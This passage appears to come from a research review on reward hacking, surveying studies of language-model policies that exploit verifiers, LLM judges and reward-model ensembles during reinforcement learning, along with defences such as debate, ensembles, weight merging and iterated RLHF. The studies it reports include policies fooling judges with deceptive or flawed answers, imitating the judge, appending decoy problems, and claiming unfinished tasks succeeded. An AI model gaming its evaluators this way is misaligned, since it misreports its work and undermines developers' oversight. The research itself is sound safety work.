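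There is separate evidence that a policy can exploit a verifier's written reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 471 problems with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, such as empty symbols or a confident opening sentence. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were usually much easier to fool than xVerify, which gives only a verdict. When a 3-billion-parameter xVerify supplied part of the reward, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given, and the policy kept improving. Larger models were fooled less often, but the tricks still sometimes worked. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 percent of the deceptive answers on average, while a model of the same size specialized in mathematics accepted 12 percent.

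A policy can still learn very well from a reasoning evaluator under the right conditions. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a policy using a reward model that reasoned about each step and had learned without access to correct answers. This policy did better on competition mathematics than one rewarded for correct answers. Other versions of the reward failed badly. Some policies appended a second problem, which the reward model graded instead of the real one. Others split their solutions into many trivial steps or merged everything into one, depending on how the reward counted steps. The success therefore depended on the details of the reward as well as the accuracy of the evaluator.

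### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

We have so far treated robustness as a property of the evaluator, but on a rival account it depends on how capable the evaluator is relative to the policy. If that account is right, a better evaluator brings no lasting benefit when policies improve just as quickly.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight success as a function of the difference in Elo ratings between the overseer and the system it oversees. Wang (2026) also cites this paper in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*

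Kenton and colleagues trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, soon passed it, and peaked at 72.6 percent. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or another participant. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the policy exploited it sooner.

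This result does not show which of the two accounts is correct. Kenton and colleagues began with the same policy each time, so weakening the judge also widened the policy's advantage. Separating the two explanations requires policy-judge pairs in which the policy's advantage is similar but the judges differ.

Wang set up such an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems published by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems after a little fine-tuning. The eight judges were frozen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's answer was right. The reward depended on how probable the judge made "Yes" relative to "No". Training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning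 method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Wang ran 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. To measure how deeply a policy exploited a judge, Wang set an acceptance threshold that 80 percent of correct answers passed at the start. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed at the start and F the share that passes later, the fooled fraction is

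h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The value of h starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy, F rose from 0.22 to 0.54, so h was 0.32/0.78, or 0.41. The table lists all 12 combinations in order of AUC, and its last two columns are averages over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Steps until h = 0.3 | Fooled fraction h | Wrong answers accepted |
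|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 0.41 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 0.65 | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 91% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 99% |
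| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 0.97 | 98% |

The judges' acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but no combination gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on average at any point in training, which is about one standard error. With the weakest judges, the policies got much worse. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

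Wang then repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 0.054 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its lack of progress in the other runs was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it may have been unable to learn much in 150 steps with any reward. The experiment therefore measures how policies exploit errors that a judge already makes, and cannot show how long a judge remains useful before overoptimization begins.

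Policies tended to exploit more skilled judges less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, policies exploited the larger judge less deeply. But size predicted exploitation poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

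Even the best judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. Most of the accepted ones were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the policy gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang sorted 220 accepted answers by their first mistake, which was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misreading of the problem in 28.

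For the dispute about the gap, Wang had chosen two comparisons in advance. The size of the judge's lead over the policy is

gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(a / (1 − a))

where a is the policy's accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the larger policy. If the gap decides, the judge with the bigger lead should hold out at least as long. Instead, the policy reached h = 0.5 against it 3.5 times sooner, after 26 steps compared with 90. The other comparison came out the same way. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge led the smaller policy by 1.76 and lasted 19 steps, whereas the 3-billion-parameter judge led the larger policy by 0.99 and lasted 37.

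These comparisons are evidence against the gap account, but only to the extent that Wang's formula captures the gap. The formula subtracts a policy's skill at solving problems from a judge's skill at recognizing solutions, and equal steps on the two scales may not mean the same thing. Over all 12 combinations, the gap correlated more weakly than AUC with both the depth and the speed of exploitation, but Wang could not formally distinguish the two measures. The combinations also share policies and judges, so the intervals understate the uncertainty.

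Wang also looked for a better early warning than AUC. Wang compared eight measures taken before training, and the calibration slope, which describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with the judge's score, did best on eight of the combinations. Wang then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on three judges from outside that set. The slope ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ranked all three correctly. A random ordering of three judges has a one in six chance of being fully correct, so the test was inconclusive.

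The largest gap in the evidence is the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved 58.5 percent of the held-out problems, almost as many as the policy. Exploitation began no earlier with this judge than with one the same size as the policy. Both judges ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the runs could not show whether the smaller judge could be exploited more severely. All of Wang's judges answered without reasoning, and all the runs used one task and one training recipe.

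Other studies suggest that the policy does matter. Raychev and colleagues kept the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and varied the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating around step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter policy reached a higher best rating around step 130. Huang and colleagues found that their original verifier accepted about a fifth of the gibberish answers in their tests, but the policy never exploited this in training. They suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw.

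The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process. An evaluator's errors determine which wrong answers can pass, and the policy's ability affects how soon it finds them. If so, a better evaluator helps even against a stronger policy, because there are fewer exploits to find. But it doesn't guarantee protection, since a small policy found exploits in gpt-oss-120b, a far more capable model.

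### Answering before grading

A judge may accept a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to reject it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems without reasoning, grade its own answers, and train on those grades. The share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. A 14-billion-parameter judge not used in the training accepted 57 percent of the wrong answers before training and 77 percent after.

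The small judge still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the policy's solution still in view, and the rate fell to 1.2 percent.

If a judge works out its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, however strong the policy is. This judge solved 93 percent of the problems when it worked on them separately, so its false acceptance rate should have been at most 7 percent. The rate of 72 percent after the instruction to recompute shows that the solution in front of the judge had influenced its answer.

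Using the judge's separate answers as the training reward produced no false acceptances among about 380 wrong answers. This change prevented exploitation but did not measurably improve the policy's accuracy. The test was also favourable, because the judge solved 93 percent of the problems and the policy solved only about 20 percent.

The ceiling offers little protection on problems that the judge cannot solve. In programming tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, then compared how often the judges accepted their picks with how often those picks passed hidden tests. Answering first narrowed the difference from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can check for a match, which rules out essays and most advice.

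For problems beyond the judge's ability, Kenton and colleagues propose debate, which uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. One copy of the policy solves the problem, another criticizes the solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic earns whatever share of the reward the solver loses. Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. A policy rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3 percent. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply in a further round brought accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge.

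Debate also rewards the critic for exploiting the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Even with a limit, the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing.

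## The view that several evaluators should be combined

A more direct use of extra models than debate is to have several evaluators score the same response and combine their scores. If the evaluators make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others, and the combined score will stay low. Developers can do this without new labels or knowing what the mistakes are. But the defence works only if the mistakes differ, so most of the dispute is about how much they do.

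### Three scoring rules

Suppose k reward models give a response the scores r_1, …, r_k. The usual ways of combining them are

mean: m = (1/k) · Σ r_i

worst case: min(r_1, …, r_k)

variance-penalized: m − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − m)²

where λ sets how much disagreement counts against a response. The table applies these rules to four invented responses, with five models and λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
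|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Excellent but unusual answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 2.10 | 0.5 | 1.78 |
| Bad answer that exploits one model | 4.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Bad answer that exploits all five | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Mean scoring ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer, because one large error outweighs four low scores. Worst-case and variance-penalized scoring, which researchers call conservative, rank that answer last. But worst-case scoring also ranks the excellent answer below the sound one because of a single low score. No rule lowers the score of the answer that exploits all five models, and that answer ranks first under both conservative rules.

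Worst-case scoring also requires all the models to use the same zero point. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so one model may score every response to a prompt three points higher than the others. That model will then rarely give the lowest score, so it will rarely affect the combined score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

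### Five models that differ only by seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared all three rules. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five small reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

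They first ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Neither conservative rule overoptimized, whether the labels were clean or noisy (some flipped). Mean scoring also avoided overoptimization on clean labels, but not on noisy ones. Compared with the average single model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent on clean labels and 75 percent on noisy ones.

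The researchers then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 steps of PPO. Without a KL penalty, conservative scoring reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it while barely lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before its gold score fell.

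During PPO, the researchers also tracked the variance among the five scores. With mean scoring, the variance nearly tripled on clean labels, and on noisy labels it started higher and grew about 2.5 times. The policy evidently drifted towards responses that some members overrated and others did not. With variance-penalized scoring on noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20 percent.

Ensembles of four reward models worked about as well as ensembles of five, and noticeably better than ensembles of three. Even when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, an ensemble beat a single model of that size. Developers can therefore combine ensembling with larger evaluators.

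### Twenty-five models and the errors they share

Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed start from the same pretrained network and may inherit the same errors. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article.

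The 25 models had similar accuracy on validation data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses on TL;DR or the assistant task, they picked different responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the one picking rated its picks higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that models from the same run shared some errors. This gap persisted in larger models.

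The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. On TL;DR, they used best-of-n with the largest reward models and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy, as rated by a still larger T5 reward model. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90 percent for one with different pretraining seeds. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually among the best ways to combine them. Taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives overall.

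Under reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's ratings eventually fell for policies trained on single reward models, and in many cases for those trained on ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. For policies trained on ensembles with different pretraining seeds, the ratings fell only when the ensemble members were the smallest size. Ratings from PaLM 2, a prompted judge that had not seen the preference data, showed more decline than the T5 model's. The T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it probably failed to detect some of the same faults.

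Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and found exploits that every kind of ensemble had missed. On the assistant task, about 8 percent of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but about half of the policy's answers did after reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Lists were equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the labels don't obviously explain the increase. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves less for a fact-checker to contradict.

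The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members disagree in useful ways about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that an exploit carries over to new problems if it depends on the form of an answer, but stays within the training problems if it is tied to one particular answer.

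### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The two studies' measurements mostly agree, although their titles seem to contradict each other. In both, ensembles helped under best-of-n, but reinforcement learning could still overoptimize against them. Their conclusions differ on whether a conservative rule and a small KL penalty solve the problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* concludes that they do, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

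The labels are one reason that several models can share the same error. Randomly flipped labels don't favour any type of response, so they are unlikely to give five models the same bias. Human mistakes are more regular. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that tired or confused annotators rely on simple signs of quality such as length, bullet points and politeness. Every model trained on such labels can learn the same shortcut, and Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks.

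The studies also judged success differently. In the experiments with flipped labels, researchers measured overoptimization as a fall in the gold score, which itself came from a reward model. If that model also gave lists higher scores, the researchers would have counted answers full of lists as progress. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the text itself, so they could find a shared exploit even when the ratings were rising.

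The training runs also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. In the earlier study, the KL divergence and gold score came from points along single runs of 3,000 steps, most of which stayed below 150 nats. A run that stops early may end before the policy starts to exploit the errors that all the ensemble members share.

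### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why conservative scoring misses these exploits. Suppose J judges use a common scale, and judge j gives a response the score

score_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the true quality, c is the error that all the judges make on this response, and u_j is an independent error of judge j's own. Then

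variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement therefore measures only the individual errors, which averaging reduces anyway. It contains no trace of the shared error c, which averaging leaves untouched.

Two hypothetical panels of five judges show that low disagreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the first, the shared error has variance 1 and the individual errors have variance 0.1, so the average score has an error variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. In the second, there is no shared error and the individual errors have variance 2, so the average score has an error variance of 0.4 and the disagreement is 1.6. The second panel disagrees 20 times as much but its average is more accurate, so a developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would choose the worse one.

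More data from the same judges would not reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives lists an extra point, lists may really be a point better, or all the judges may overrate them by a point. Both cases produce identical scores for every response, so no statistic computed from the scores can distinguish them. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any function to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. To detect a shared error, a developer needs outside evidence of quality or an additional assumption.

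### How many judges a panel is worth

If each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the panel's average is as accurate as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0.5, five judges count as 5/3, or about 1.7, and twenty count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Even an unlimited number would count as only two, since J_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. Lowering the correlation is worth much more. Five judges with ρ = 0.2 count as 2.8, which is more than any number of judges with ρ = 0.5.

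Afrin and Shihab then ask how much a search can exploit the error that remains. Let v = σ²/J_eff be the variance of the average score's error, and suppose its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. If z_1, …, z_K are the errors on K candidates, the same kind of argument that gave Aouad and colleagues' bound shows that

E(max z_k) ≤ √(2v · log K)

This is the most by which the panel can overstate the quality of its chosen response on average, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The chosen response can be worse than the best candidate by at most twice this amount. The panel chooses it over the best candidate only if its error exceeds the best candidate's by at least the quality lost, and that difference cannot be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest errors. These limits hold even if the candidates are not independent.

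With σ = 1 and 16 candidates, the bound on overstatement is 2.35 for a single judge and 1.82 for five judges with ρ = 0.5. A single judge with 100 candidates has the same bound as five of these judges with about 2,150, and adding more judges can't raise that number above 10,000. If a single judge allows n candidates for a given bound, a panel with this correlation allows at most n². These figures come from an upper bound, so the real overstatement may be smaller.

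The researchers also tried combining five real evaluators on grade-school mathematics. For each of 120 test problems, the evaluators chose among 32 answers from a small model that was right only 3 percent of the time. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The plain average picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the best single evaluator did so for 9. None of the more elaborate rules, including both conservative ones, picked correct answers for more than 13, and the differences between rules were too small to be meaningful. Compared with the average single evaluator, the panel gained 2.8 percentage points and overstated quality less.

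### Strong judges err on the same items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated judges' errors are, using nine large language models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

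The panel reached 72.0 percent accuracy, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the panel trailed the best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. However, a developer may not know which judge is best, and using a panel avoids having to guess.

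Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation, which averaged 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average to 0.46. Part of the correlation may come from the task, because people often disagree about these sentences and the majority label is not always clearly right. But on a benchmark of preferences with settled answers, nine judges still counted as only 2.0 independent judges.

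*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses panels to check labels for online shopping data, reports somewhat better results. Its 21 judge configurations, several of which used the same model family, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added much more than a new prompt. The panel still beat every individual judge, which shows that a panel can be useful even if its effective number is low, though most of the 21 members added very little.

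The same problem appears when judges grade agents that operate a computer. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers, and had people decide whether each had succeeded. The best of the 27 judges they tested was right 89.7 percent of the time. The top judges agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge, at several times the cost.

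The kappa alone is weak evidence of shared error, because accurate judges agree whenever they are both right. Two judges that are each right 90 percent of the time would have a kappa of about 0.64 on balanced data even if their errors were independent. The result of the vote is stronger evidence. Three independent judges with 90 percent accuracy would reach about 97 percent by majority vote, a gain of seven points.

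Sun and colleagues also found that every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success, often because the agent had claimed at the end that it was done. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one. A policy rewarded by a vote of these judges could therefore gain from claiming success, whichever judges took part. Liu and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, also suggest that judges share weaknesses, since a policy trained against one small judge learned tricks that worked on two much larger ones.

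At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99 percent of the attempts. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the pool contains useful information that a vote cannot extract. But this measure is a poor guide to what a better rule for combining verdicts could achieve, because a pool of one judge that always accepts and another that always rejects would score 100 percent.

They put the panel to more practical use in building training data for a new reward model. They kept only attempts on which the votes were nearly unanimous and the strongest judges all agreed, which left about 85 percent of the pool. This filter removes many errors made by individual judges, but it keeps attempts that all the judges wrongly accept, so some of their shared leniency may carry over to the new model.

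### Merging the models into one

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Ramé and colleagues avoid this by averaging the models' weights, instead of their scores, into a single model. They fine-tune the reward models from the same pretrained network, with different settings, data orders and starting checkpoints. Averaging the weights of several networks normally produces a useless model, but the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough for the average to work.

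Averaging weights also changes what the model relies on. In a simplified two-layer model, suppose each training run learns to use a feature with probability p. When developers average the scores of many such models, the feature gets weight p. When they average the weights, it gets p², because it has to appear in both layers. A feature that one run in five learns has a weight of 0.2 in the averaged scores but only 0.04 in the merged model, while a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both.

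Merging the evaluators into one model is an improvement if the main problem is the quirks of single runs. When a quarter of the training labels were flipped, the merged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. But merging does not protect against a preference for length or lists that every run learns. It also requires the evaluators to start from the same pretrained network, so it cannot use the differences between pretraining runs that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

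In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with a merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons, as judged by the model that had supplied the preference labels. Even with merging, the policy's rating from a separate, larger reward model rose and then collapsed. Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak rating, possibly because the four additional models were less accurate.

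Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one network. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", one of which is always active while a router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, they merge the experts back into an ordinary reward model. In PPO runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01, their best versions generally led to higher gold scores than either a merged model like Ramé and colleagues' or mean, worst-case and variance-penalized ensembles of four models. Gold scores with these versions still fell after peaking, but much less than with a single ordinary model.

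The reward models in this comparison were weak. On one standard set of helpfulness preferences, the ordinary reward model was right 44.6 percent of the time, which is below chance, and the best merged model was right 57.6 percent of the time. The gold model was larger but was trained on the same preference data. The result shows that merging can stabilize a poor reward model, but it is weaker evidence that merging can stabilize a good one.

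### What changes under reinforcement learning

Best-of-n draws all its candidates from the starting policy, so it encounters errors shared by every member of an ensemble only as often as that policy triggers them. If one response in a million exploits such an error, a search through 12,500 candidates will include one of these responses for about one prompt in 80. Errors peculiar to one member may be much more common, and combining the scores reduces them. An ensemble can therefore do well in a large best-of-n test that rarely triggers its shared errors.

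Under reinforcement learning, a shared error that is rare at first can become common, because each update makes responses that exploit it more likely. The ensemble may even narrow the policy's exploits to the shared errors, because a conservative rule for combining scores gives full reward to an exploit that works on every evaluator but little to one that works on a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab's guarantee has the same gap. It covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if, given everything the search has seen, the panel's error on the next candidate still averages zero and has the same limited spread. A policy that has learned which features the judges overrate will mostly produce candidates that the panel scores too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore warn that the guarantee does not extend to training in which this happens.

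A developer would also get no warning from the ensemble's own scores. In the PPO runs with variance-penalized scoring, disagreement among the five reward models rose by only about 20 percent. The developer could see the same small rise whether the policy was improving or had found an error that all five models share.

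## The view that evaluators should be trained on what the strong search finds

When every evaluator in a panel makes the same error, their scores don't reveal it, so a developer needs outside evidence about the responses that exploit it. The strong search produces many of these responses, so a developer can run it, label the high-scoring outputs, and train the evaluator on them. The argument is that an evaluator must be corrected on the kind of output it will score in use, and that neither a larger model nor a panel can replace those corrections.

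The argument depends on how often each response appears in the training data. A wrong score for a very rare response adds almost nothing to the evaluator's training loss. Once reinforcement learning has made that response common, a new sample from the policy will contain many copies of it, and the same error will dominate the loss.

The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a reward model on labelled comparisons.
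2. Optimize a policy against it.
3. Sample new responses from the optimized policy, which the reward model will mostly score highly.
4. Label them, with people or with a more reliable evaluator.
5. Retrain the reward model on the new labels, usually together with the old ones, and go back to step 2.

Energy models trained with persistent chains go through a similar cycle without any labels.

### Online preference training

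In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop at Anthropic with 52-billion-parameter language models. Their reward model agreed with people less often when both responses in a pair had high scores. Some decline was expected because two good responses are harder to tell apart, but they also blamed a lack of high-scoring responses in the data. They called their remedy iterated online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

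They collected comparisons from progressively stronger optimizers. The first 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness came from a model without any preference training. Another 52,000 came from best-of-n sampling, mostly with n = 16, against a reward model trained on the first set. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks. The final reward model was right on 74, 70 and 67 percent of held-out comparisons from the three sources, respectively, so the comparisons became harder to judge as the responses improved.

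To check that the benefit did not come from having more data, the researchers trained one reward model on the 44,000 original comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each source. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data model. The comparison is imperfect because the crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved, so the later labels may also have been more accurate. The mixture also included the best-of-16 data, so the result does not show how much the data from the reinforcement-learning policies contributed. Even with the online data, crowdworkers' ratings of the online policies did not match the reward model's predictions.

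Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the data that the next reward model learns from. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

### What k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining. A run that takes the policy a distance d from its starting point, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, gains d(α − β·log d) in gold score. They made two assumptions. Every retrained reward model has the same α and β as the first one, and distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a distance d in all. The total gain is then

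k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d(α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

Retraining adds the final term, β·d·log k. With β = 0.1, d = 7.4 and k = 4, this term is 0.1 × 7.4 × 1.39, or about 1.0. If α is 0.3, as in the earlier invented example, a single run peaks at this distance with a gain of 0.74, and four rounds would raise the gain to about 1.77.

Retraining helps in this calculation because most of the damage comes late in a run. Each of the four rounds has a length of only 1.85, so it stays on the early part of the curve, where the gold score climbs fastest. Each round moves the policy a KL divergence of 3.4 nats from where that round began, yet the policy ends 55 nats from the original. That requires every round to push in much the same direction, as successive PPO updates seemed to do within a single run. If the directions were unrelated, the policy would end only about 14 nats away.

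Gao and colleagues point out limits to this estimate. Retraining does not change the α term, so it does not address independent noise in the scores. The formula also cannot hold for very large k. Because log k has no upper limit, the formula implies that dividing a fixed distance into ever shorter rounds would bring unlimited gains. This absurd result follows from the fitted curve's infinite slope at d = 0. They expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance but did not measure that distance.

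### Measured gains over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the loop with a gold model, which let them measure true quality in every round. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the proxies mostly 70 million. In each of four rounds, they labelled a pair of responses to each of 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

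In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at such distances if the policy had restarted each round from the original fine-tuned model. The proxy and gold scores drew closer with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

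Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, that proxy had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and more data reduces overoptimization wherever it comes from. Two other versions test the argument for the loop better because they kept the dataset at its original size. One used only the newest labels, and the other drew equally on every round. Both did much better than the first round, so the same number of labels helps more when the responses come from an optimized policy.

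Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the proxies from successive rounds. At 70 million parameters, averaging the proxies' scores or weights worked no better than using the newest proxy alone. At 160 million, using the mean or worst-case score came close to the results from pooling all the labels.

Restarting the policy from the original model was the most robust option. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, and its responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights brought steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

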